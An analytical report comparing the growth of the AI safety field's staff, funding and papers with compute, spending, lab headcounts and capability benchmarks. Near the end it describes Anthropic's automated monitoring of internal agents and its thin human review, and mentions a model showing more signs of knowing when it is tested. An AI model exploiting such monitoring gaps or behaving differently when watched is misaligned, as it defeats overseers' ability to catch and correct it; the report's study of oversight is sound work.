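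Organisations also need people to run them, and one without a head of operations may be unable to hire several researchers it could otherwise afford. Zurek found that vacancies for generalists, such as operations and programme staff, often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers want both professional experience and commitment to reducing AI risk, but mostly find people with only one of the two. Most fellowships select for research skills, so generalists have few ways to gain whichever they lack. Some hiring managers think an experienced outsider can learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks, while others want someone who already knows the field.

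Policy organisations face further restrictions. Many jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. Zurek knew of 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for such work and guessed that a few hundred people a year complete them. Very little has been published on what policy employers need.

Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, by one estimate cited by Zurek. Funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, or $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker. Grantmaking teams are growing quickly from a small base. Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled. Zurek suspects that they could not grow much faster without getting worse at the job. A grantmaker told her that foundations often hire young people and train them, because an experienced safety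 researcher is usually more valuable in their current job.

### The dispute over faster growth

Kidd thinks the field is short of founders and training capacity. Researchers get more status, and often better pay, than people who start organisations, so potential founders do research or leave the field. Kidd also blames excessive caution. An influential 2022 memo warned that rapid recruitment would dilute the quality of the field, and some grantmakers deliberately held back young organisations. Meanwhile, AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year.

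McAleese's counts partly support him, because new organisations added far more technical staff than established ones did. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written when Apollo Research was new, makes a similar case from one hiring round, which drew enough good candidates to staff a handful of new organisations. But Zurek found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of founders. New organisations also need experienced people, and often have to hire them away from existing organisations.

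Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, argued in the comments on Kidd's post that inexperienced founders are likely to fail, because they must make difficult judgements without a mentor and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without a very experienced co-founder. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research organisations, but thought founders of training programmes or advocacy groups could learn on the job.

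Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, said the bottleneck is a lack of founders with good judgement about which work matters, rather than scale. Anyone who simply wants the field to be larger, he said, can join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb a great many people. A safety organisation doing useless work can keep growing as long as its funders approve, whereas a company that makes something useless eventually loses its customers.

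The dispute over dilution is mostly about whether selection still works in a larger field. Kidd's strongest argument is that programmes can keep their standards high, forums can moderate weak posts, and funders can cut grants if growth goes wrong. Most talented people work elsewhere, so recruiting more of them need not lower the average, and even if it did, the larger field could produce more good work in total. Habryka replied that people who want to join a field learn to imitate whatever its selectors look for, which makes the selectors' evidence less reliable. Some of the people the field rejects will also press it to lower its standards.

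Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar for four years without much pressure from rejected applicants, and pointed to its falling acceptance rate. Habryka was not convinced, because the rate would also fall if more people were gaming the process. He thought the typical fellow had become worse, and claimed that half could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed this, saying that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. He acknowledged that more mentors now want people who can run experiments and care less about strategy.

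The two men are partly measuring different things, since fellows could have become better engineers while thinking less about why the work matters. One commenter who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought the fourth had more impressive fellows at the top but also more very weak ones. In the eighth, the commenter had met some people with no particular concern about existential risk, though most were very concerned. This is one person's impression, but it gives some support to both men.

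Another commenter compared the danger to "Eternal September", the period in the 1990s when new users joined Usenet discussion groups faster than they could learn the groups' customs. This objection is much stronger against the hundredfold expansion Kidd mentions than against his tenfold one. At the current growth rate of 25 percent a year, if nobody leaves the field, a fifth of its members at the end of any year joined during that year. A tenfold expansion needs 33 percent growth, which raises the share of newcomers only slightly, to 25 percent. A hundredfold expansion needs 78 percent growth, which raises it to 44 percent.

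In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, Kidd (2023) called three objections to fast growth "real and important concerns": dilution, too few jobs, and recruits who end up advancing AI capabilities. By 2025 he wrote that he did not really understand the worry about dilution.

The concern that safety training leads people into capabilities work has some basis. A commenter who had helped recruit for AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020 said that the workshops' clearest effect on any participant was to prompt a move into capabilities work at OpenAI. Such cases appear to be uncommon at MATS. Its 2024 survey identified three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. Kidd later estimated that about 2 percent of alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies. He has also argued that an extra person makes more difference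 in safety than in capabilities because safety is more neglected. That is a good argument about typical recruits, but a few exceptional ones could still do a lot of harm.

A larger group, about 22 percent of alumni, works on safety at for-profit companies. One critic asked why a field short of money should train staff for companies that can easily afford to recruit their own. Kidd thinks safety work at these companies is valuable and wants more people to do it. Habryka thinks it has done little to make AI safer and has led many people to understate the danger. If Habryka is right, a headcount that includes company staff overstates the field's progress.

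MATS is now testing Kidd's view. It intends to double its staff, and has added a third cohort each year and a track for people who want to start organisations or do field-building. The first autumn cohort was due to finish on 4 December 2026. If training places and founders were the main limit, more people should find jobs in 2027. If supervisors are the main limit, more of these fellows will move on to funded extensions and second fellowships instead.

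## How fast AI capabilities and their inputs are growing

AI developers also have to find and train staff, but much of AI's progress comes from computing power, which they can buy. Computing power, spending, workforces and test scores have all risen quickly, though at very different rates.

### Computing power and its cost

In November 2026 Epoch AI updated its growth rates for training compute, training cost, chip sales and chip performance. The table lists them with two other measures, the size of the largest AI data centre and the capital expenditure (capex) of the largest cloud companies.

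| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5x | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Capex of the largest cloud companies | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 years |

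The training compute of the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year for this trend. Over five years, 4x annual growth compounds to about a 1,000-fold increase, and 6x to nearly 8,000-fold. The recent part of the trend is the least certain because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes, there is little data on the leading companies' closed models after early 2025.

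Developers increase training compute by using more chips at once, training for longer and switching to better chips. In terms of money,

training compute = training cost × calculations per dollar

If cost grows 3.5x a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49x, compute should grow about 5.2x, which is close to the measured 5x. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest. The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Performance per dollar also grew unevenly, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

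The chip sales figure covers the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures, then converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match the peak speed of the chips sold. Computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

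Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The stock of installed chips can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge in sales, but if sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply because each training run uses only a small part of the world's chips. But if the largest run grows 5x a year while chip sales grow 2.5x, the run's size relative to sales doubles each year. Developers can sustain this only while they can take chips from other uses.

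Counting H100 equivalents also misses some improvements. Running a finished model, known as inference, depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as the chips' peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for computing power alone.

### Capital expenditure

Most of the money for these chips comes from a few cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, which rent computing power to AI developers and use some of it themselves. The investment company Vanguard publishes their combined capital spending in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

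| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (consensus forecast) | about 1,100 | about +42% |

Capex grew by an average of 72 percent a year from 2023 to 2026, but 2023 was a low point, and the average from 2020 is only 41 percent.

The 2026 figure must be partly a forecast, since the year is not over. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put spending at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1 percent of Epoch AI's projection. If Vanguard counts the same companies, they would have to spend an average of about $207 billion a quarter for the rest of the year to reach $777 billion. The 2027 figure is a consensus forecast,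 not guidance from the companies, although Epoch AI's newsletter also gives more than $1 trillion for that year.

These totals cover all the long-lived assets the companies buy, including those unrelated to AI. Even the AI portion does not all add computing power immediately. Axios points out that some of it pays for data centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, or for maintaining existing systems.

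This affects the level of AI spending more than its growth rate. Computing power sold grew 2.5x a year while performance per dollar improved 1.49x, which implies that spending on AI chips grew about 68 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI sales have grown about 70 percent a year since the 2023 surge. Both rates are close to the growth in total capex.

The companies may find it harder to keep up this pace. As of June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings.

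### Staff

One reader of McAleese's 2025 recount of AI safety staff inferred that the capabilities field was growing "more like 30-40% per year", somewhat faster than McAleese's 21 percent for technical safety staff. The reader said that OpenAI's workforce had grown from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers published each year had roughly doubled every two years. Others later repeated this rough inference as if it were a measurement.

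The reader's figures imply several different growth rates. A tenfold increase in four years is 78 percent a year, because 10^(1/4) = 1.78. Tripling in four years is 32 percent a year, and doubling every two years is 41 percent. The 30 to 40 percent range fits the papers and the minimum growth at Anthropic and DeepMind, but it is about half the rate at OpenAI. The number of papers accepted by the three large machine-learning conferences grew by 29 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, a little more slowly than the reader thought.

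Newer staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic give much higher rates.

| Company | Earlier count | Later count | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 (February 2023) | about 4,500 (March 2026) | 2.2x |
| Anthropic | 85 (start of 2023) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 3.0x |
| Anthropic, since 2024 only | about 940 (end of 2024) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 2.7x |

The 2023 counts come from The Information, a technology news site. Tetley (2026) gives the later OpenAI figure and the company's plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of 2026, citing a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic's more recent figures come from the registration statement for its stock market listing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

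OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and only 375 in February 2023, so nearly all of the tenfold rise in staff came after the release of ChatGPT. The 78 percent average combines a slow period with a later one in which staff more than doubled each year.

There is no equally good series for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI warns that DeepMind's headcount is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's total would include support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside DeepMind. Companies also differ in how much work they outsource.

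Many of the new employees do not develop AI. Epoch AI analyzed job advertisements and found that sales and related roles rose in one year from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Openings are a rough guide to hiring, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. But sales hiring is too small to explain the gap between these companies' growth and the reader's estimate. If 31 percent of the people Anthropic added after 2024 worked in sales, and none of its earlier staff did, the rest of the company would still have grown about 2.3x a year.

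Far more people work on AI than these companies employ. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. It counted people whose jobs need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI. CSET trained a program to recognise such roles in job advertisements, then used employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce.

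This definition excludes people who merely use AI at work, so the total is much lower than previous counts. Most of the 519,000 must still work outside the leading developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic together have only around 2 percent as many employees. CSET's estimate is for a single date, so it gives no growth rate for the workforce. CSET also found 331,445 advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025, about a fifth of all such advertisements since 2010, but these measure demand for new staff, and some are for replacing people who left.

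The leading companies can also grow by hiring people who already develop AI elsewhere, which does not enlarge the total workforce. A growth rate of 30 to 40 percent may be about right for machine-learning research as a whole, if the number of papers is a fair guide to the number of researchers, but it is much too low for the companies that build the most capable models.

### Measures of capability

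Any single test of AI capabilities stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many tests into one scale. According to the website Globaia, the index gives each model a single score and uses the results of models that took several tests to estimate how hard each test is. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

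Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It recalculates the index as it adds models and tests, which can shift older scores by a few points.

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and non-reasoning models, using only those that were the best of their kind when they came out. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by about 6 points a year. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line, and rises by 14 points a year. That initial lead equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

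An earlier analysis by Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and found that scores rose about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. It used models from as far back as December 2021, whose scores are very uncertain. The two analyses give slightly different rates, but in both the pace roughly doubled.

The reasoning line also matches the score of a later model. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026, and it gives a score of about 166 for mid-September. GPT-6 Astra, which led the index that month, scored 166. Progress was less smooth than the line suggests, since no model beat June's record in the following two months.

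A high score on the index does not guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organization gave its own work to the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

METR, the independent model tester, has a measure with more natural units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, judged by how long the same task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent on each task several times and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve has roughly the form

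P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, and b sets how steeply the chance falls. When t = h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, or grown 3.3x a year. A new version with more long tasks, released in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023, or growth of about 7x a year (METR 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, interprets the update as growth of about 10x a year. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share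 of compute spending.

The newest models are the hardest to measure this way. Only 5 of METR's 31 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human completion times, and the rest have estimates. In May 2026 METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable, so it cannot yet say whether the 4.3-month doubling time has continued. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when METR judges the whole result instead of scoring it automatically.

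### Linear scores and exponential inputs

The ECI has risen in a straight line while training compute has grown exponentially. These trends are compatible if each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points, as in

score = a + b × log10(training compute)

where a and b are constants. Fivefold annual growth adds 0.7 to the logarithm each year, so the score rises by 0.7 × b. A gain of 14 points a year corresponds to about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

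This calculation does not show that compute caused the whole gain. Training compute grew at about the same rate before and after September 2024, but the annual gain in the ECI more than doubled, so better training methods and longer reasoning must account for much of the difference. Efficiency has also improved. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

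Whether progress looks linear or exponential can also depend on the scale. When Epoch AI compared METR's measure with the ECI, it took the logarithm of the time horizon, which turned METR's exponential curve into roughly a straight line. At the latest rate, the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, so each doubling corresponds to about 5 ECI points. Conversely, an index equal to 2^(ECI/5) would rank every model in the same order as the ECI does, but would grow exponentially, by about 7x a year.

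A percentage growth rate for the ECI has no meaning because the index's zero point is arbitrary. A gain of 14 points is 8 percent of GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, but if Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same gain would be 21 percent. Time horizons do not have this problem, because zero hours is a real zero. However, doubling the length of a task does not necessarily double its value or its danger.

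### Limits to compute growth

In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that compute at the top companies could not keep growing at its recent rate for many more years. The argument starts from the share of the world's AI computing power that these companies already use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives later estimates for five developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Computing power (million H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
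|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100 equivalents using assumptions about the mix of chips, and got a 17-fold increase in two years, or about 4x a year. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to estimate how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research and other uses.

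The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million. Allowing for the delay between selling chips and switching them on, the May article put the world's working total at 12 to 16 million, so the five developers used between 38 and 51 percent of it. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used about 15 to 20 percent. Companies outside the five used the rest for purposes such as recommending content, generating images and running less advanced language models.

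OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 percent within five. If the total instead grows 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would need all of it in about three and a half years to keep up their 4x growth.

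After that, the companies could grow only as fast as the total. Continued 4x growth would require the industry to produce 4x as much new computing power each year as the year before. With performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year, annual spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1 percent of the world's annual economic output, so the 2030 figure would be nearly a fifth of today's output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

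The argument depends on the top companies continuing to grow faster than everyone else, and recent evidence suggests they are. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Demand is not limiting their growth. Epoch AI reported an estimate that demand for model output was growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing 3x to 4x.

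In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* used Anthropic's infrastructure plans to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth, even though the largest developers were planning projects that cost far more than their profits. This is compatible with the May argument, which concerns a time several years from now when a few companies already use most of the supply.

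Training runs could also grow faster than a company's total computing power for some time. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. A company could make its largest run bigger by moving compute from these other uses, but it would lose revenue or run fewer experiments.

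The largest data centres offer an early sign of slower growth. The computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and was 1.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2026. Two more doublings would bring it to 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice the size of today's largest, should reach only 3.7 million by then. Another site could overtake it, but a data centre of this kind takes about two years to build, so construction would probably have to be under way already.

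AI progress would continue even if companies' annual spending stopped rising, because they would still add chips and improve their training methods, increasingly with help from AI. Forecasts in Vanguard's figures show capital spending levelling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If AI's share of that spending stayed the same and chips kept improving at their recent rate, the computing power added each year would still grow by about 50 percent annually.

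## Safety and capability growth side by side

Whether AI safety is gaining on AI capabilities depends on the measure. The number of safety papers has grown faster than the number of other machine-learning papers, but the leading AI companies have hired much faster than the safety field has. Safety funding has grown faster than spending on data centres but more slowly than the revenue of the companies that build the best models.

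In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. It was growing at an annualised 8x when he wrote in 2026. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

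| Comparison | Safety, growth per year | Capabilities, growth per year | Safety's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: technical safety staff and machine-learning researchers, 2022–2025 | 1.26x | 1.3x to 1.4x (rough inference) | Losing slowly |
| People: technical safety staff and all staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2022–2023 | 1.26x | 2.2x and 3.0x | Losing fast |
| Dollars: Coefficient Giving's safety commitments and large cloud companies' capex, 2024–2026 | 2.4x | 1.8x | Gaining |
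| Dollars: the same commitments and OpenAI's compute spending, 2025–2026 | 2.8x | 3.1x | Losing slightly |
| Dollars: the same commitments and leading AI companies' revenue, 2024–2025 | 2.1x | 4.7x | Losing fast |
| Papers: safety papers and other papers at three large conferences, 2022–2025 | 2.5x | 1.3x | Gaining fast |
| Unlike units: technical safety staff and training compute | 1.26x | 5x | Losing, but the units differ |

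Both comparisons of people show safety staff falling behind, but by very different amounts. If the technical safety field grows by 26 percent a year and machine-learning research grows by 35 percent, the ratio of safety staff to researchers falls by about 7 percent a year. At the start of 2023, the field had about 65 people for every 100 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. If it had kept growing at 26 percent a year, it would have about 8 for every 100 in 2026. The comparison with company staff exaggerates the decline, because the two companies were a small part of the industry in 2023 and many of their new employees sell products.

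Papers show the clearest gain for safety, but the comparison omits the capabilities research that companies keep to themselves.

Comparing safety headcount with training compute is common and gives the most alarming result. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at 5x a year, so the number of safety researchers per unit of compute falls by about 75 percent a year, or to a thousandth in five years. But capabilities staff are also growing more slowly than compute, so the falling ratio is weak evidence about the balance between safety and capabilities. OpenAI's workforce, for example, grew 2.2x a year, so its number of employees per unit of training compute fell by more than half each year.

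### Dollars against dollars

Coefficient Giving is the only large safety funder with consistent figures for 2024 through 2026. The following ratios divide the large cloud companies' capital expenditure by Coefficient Giving's commitments.

| Year | Coefficient Giving's safety commitments ($ million) | Cloud companies' capex ($ billion) | Capex per dollar committed | Absolute gap ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
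| 2024 | 168 | 241 | 1,430 | 241 |
| 2025 | 351 | 416 | 1,190 | 416 |
| 2026 (expected) | 1,000 | 777 | 780 | 776 |

Commitments rose about sixfold and capex a little more than threefold, so the ratio of capex to commitments fell from about 1,400:1 to under 800:1, but the absolute gap more than tripled. The cloud companies increased their spending by about $640 for every extra dollar Coefficient Giving committed. If commitments had grown by only 25 percent a year, the ratio would have risen to nearly 3,000:1.

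A single funder is a narrow basis for this comparison. With Manifund's total for 13 funders, the ratio also falls, from about 740:1 in 2025 to 420:1 in 2026, although several of the entries in that total are guesses. Neither total includes the AI companies' own safety spending.

Capex is money spent during the year, whereas commitments may be paid out over several years. If grantees receive each commitment in three equal yearly payments, and McAleese's estimates are used for 2022 and 2023, the ratio falls from about 2,500:1 in 2024 to 1,500:1 in 2026. It starts higher and improves less than the ratio based on full commitments.

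Capex is also too broad, since it includes assets unrelated to AI, as well as computing power that the leading developers do not use. Counting a fixed share of capex would lower the ratio in every year without changing the trend, but a rising AI share would change the trend. If AI had accounted for half of capex in 2024 and 80 percent in 2026, the ratio would have improved only from about 720:1 to 620:1. This scenario is probably too pessimistic, since spending on AI chips seems to have grown at about the same rate as total capex.

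OpenAI's compute spending more closely tracks the work that worries safety researchers, although much of it pays for serving customers. It was about 46 times Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 and will be about 50 times in 2026 if both forecasts hold. Safety funding has roughly kept pace with compute spending at this one leading developer, after nearly tripling in a year. It has kept up less well with revenue, which matters because companies use revenue to pay for later compute.

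### Does safety work have to grow with AI?

People often infer that safety must be falling behind because capabilities are growing faster. This follows only if the amount of safety work needed grows with capabilities. Suppose that the work needed, W, depends on training compute, C, as

W = k × C^a

where k and a are constants. If a = 1, ten times as much compute requires ten times as much safety work. If a = 0, the work is a fixed set of problems that does not grow at all. When compute grows 5x a year, the work grows by a factor of 5^a, so safety effort that multiplies by s each year keeps up only if a is no more than ln(s)/ln(5).

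Technical headcount grows 1.26x a year, which puts the limit on a at 0.14. At that rate, the field keeps pace only if ten times as much compute creates less than 1.4 times as much safety work. Coefficient Giving's commitments grow 2.4x a year, which puts the limit at 0.55 and allows the work to grow up to 3.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Nobody has measured a, and it probably differs between kinds of safety work.

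Several people close to the leading companies argue that safety work grows as models become more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that more capable models are harder to understand. He added that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). If each generation is harder to study than the last, a safety team of constant size will understand less of each new model.

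The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applied similar reasoning to test results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's newest models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz sees this as falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to become harder. His conclusion depends on those two expectations, but they are plausible. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

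McAleese defended the opposite view when a reader compared the 1,100 people in his recount with the millions who work in renewable energy. He replied that the number of people needed varies widely between problems: the Apollo programme took about 400,000, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. He thought the closest historical comparisons were technical projects focused on a specific challenge, and concluded from them that a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major problem. If AI safety is like those projects, the field could be large enough within a few years, however much compute the companies buy.

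The reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. That is a good reason to recruit more people than the best estimate requires, but it does not show that the need keeps growing. McAleese's argument has a different weakness. A project with a specific goal ends when it reaches that goal, but safety researchers study systems that companies replace every few months.

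Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows how the two views can both be partly right. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff look at about 50 of the most serious.

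The automated checking grows in proportion to the number of agents, but people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. With ten times as many agents, staff would have to read about 500 cases a week to keep reviewing the same share, or Anthropic could send them only the 50 most serious. The second option keeps the human work constant, but it is safe only if the automated review ranks the cases correctly. Someone has to keep testing the ranking, and test it again when the agents change.

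#### Fixed problems with a moving deadline

Safety work can fall behind when AI progress speeds up, even if the problems it must solve stay the same, because there is less time to solve them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, made the related point that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement.

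A field that grows exponentially does most of its work late, so halving the available time cuts its total work by more than half. For example, a field of 1,100 people growing by 25 percent a year would do about 24,500 person-years of work in eight years, but only about 7,100 in four years, which is 71 percent less. If the problems needed 10,000 person-years, the field would finish in about five years, in time for an eight-year deadline but not a four-year one.

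Companies can also give safety research more time by slowing capability development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. Both developers regard the pace of capabilities as something they could adjust, whereas comparisons of growth rates usually treat it as given.

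### AI as research labour

All the headcounts assume that a person represents a roughly constant amount of research. That was reasonable in 2022, but AI now does part of the work. Research capacity is better described as

capacity = number of people × output per person

so a doubling of output per person adds as much as three years of hiring at 25 percent a year. The best evidence on how much AI contributes comes from one company, Anthropic, and mostly concerns AI development in general instead of safety research.

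In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. To measure AI's share of the work, Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

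Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. The company based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI, and the lack of a standard method that other companies could follow.

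The 26 percent figure measures who does the work, not how much more work gets done. METR addressed that question in November after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI.

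Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a wider range for METR's overall conclusion, about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the information could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

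#### Why output per person is hard to measure

Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Multiplying the safety field's headcount by 12 would be a mistake, because the pace of progress had only doubled. Timing partly explains the gap, since the newest model had finished training shortly before METR reported, while the pace figure covers a whole year. Research also has to wait for experiments and computing power, so a team's progress speeds up by less than its members' productivity rises.

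People's estimates of how much faster they work with AI are also likely to exaggerate how much more they achieve. In a survey of AI use that asked about both speed and value, METR (2026) explained that people may use AI to quickly do tasks that would not have been worth doing without it. Counting the time saved on these tasks overstates the gain. METR notes that speed estimates can also leave out the value of tasks that AI makes possible, but thinks they overstate the gain overall.

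Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate output per person from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research involves more than coding, so output would rise by less, but every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes longer code for the same result, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

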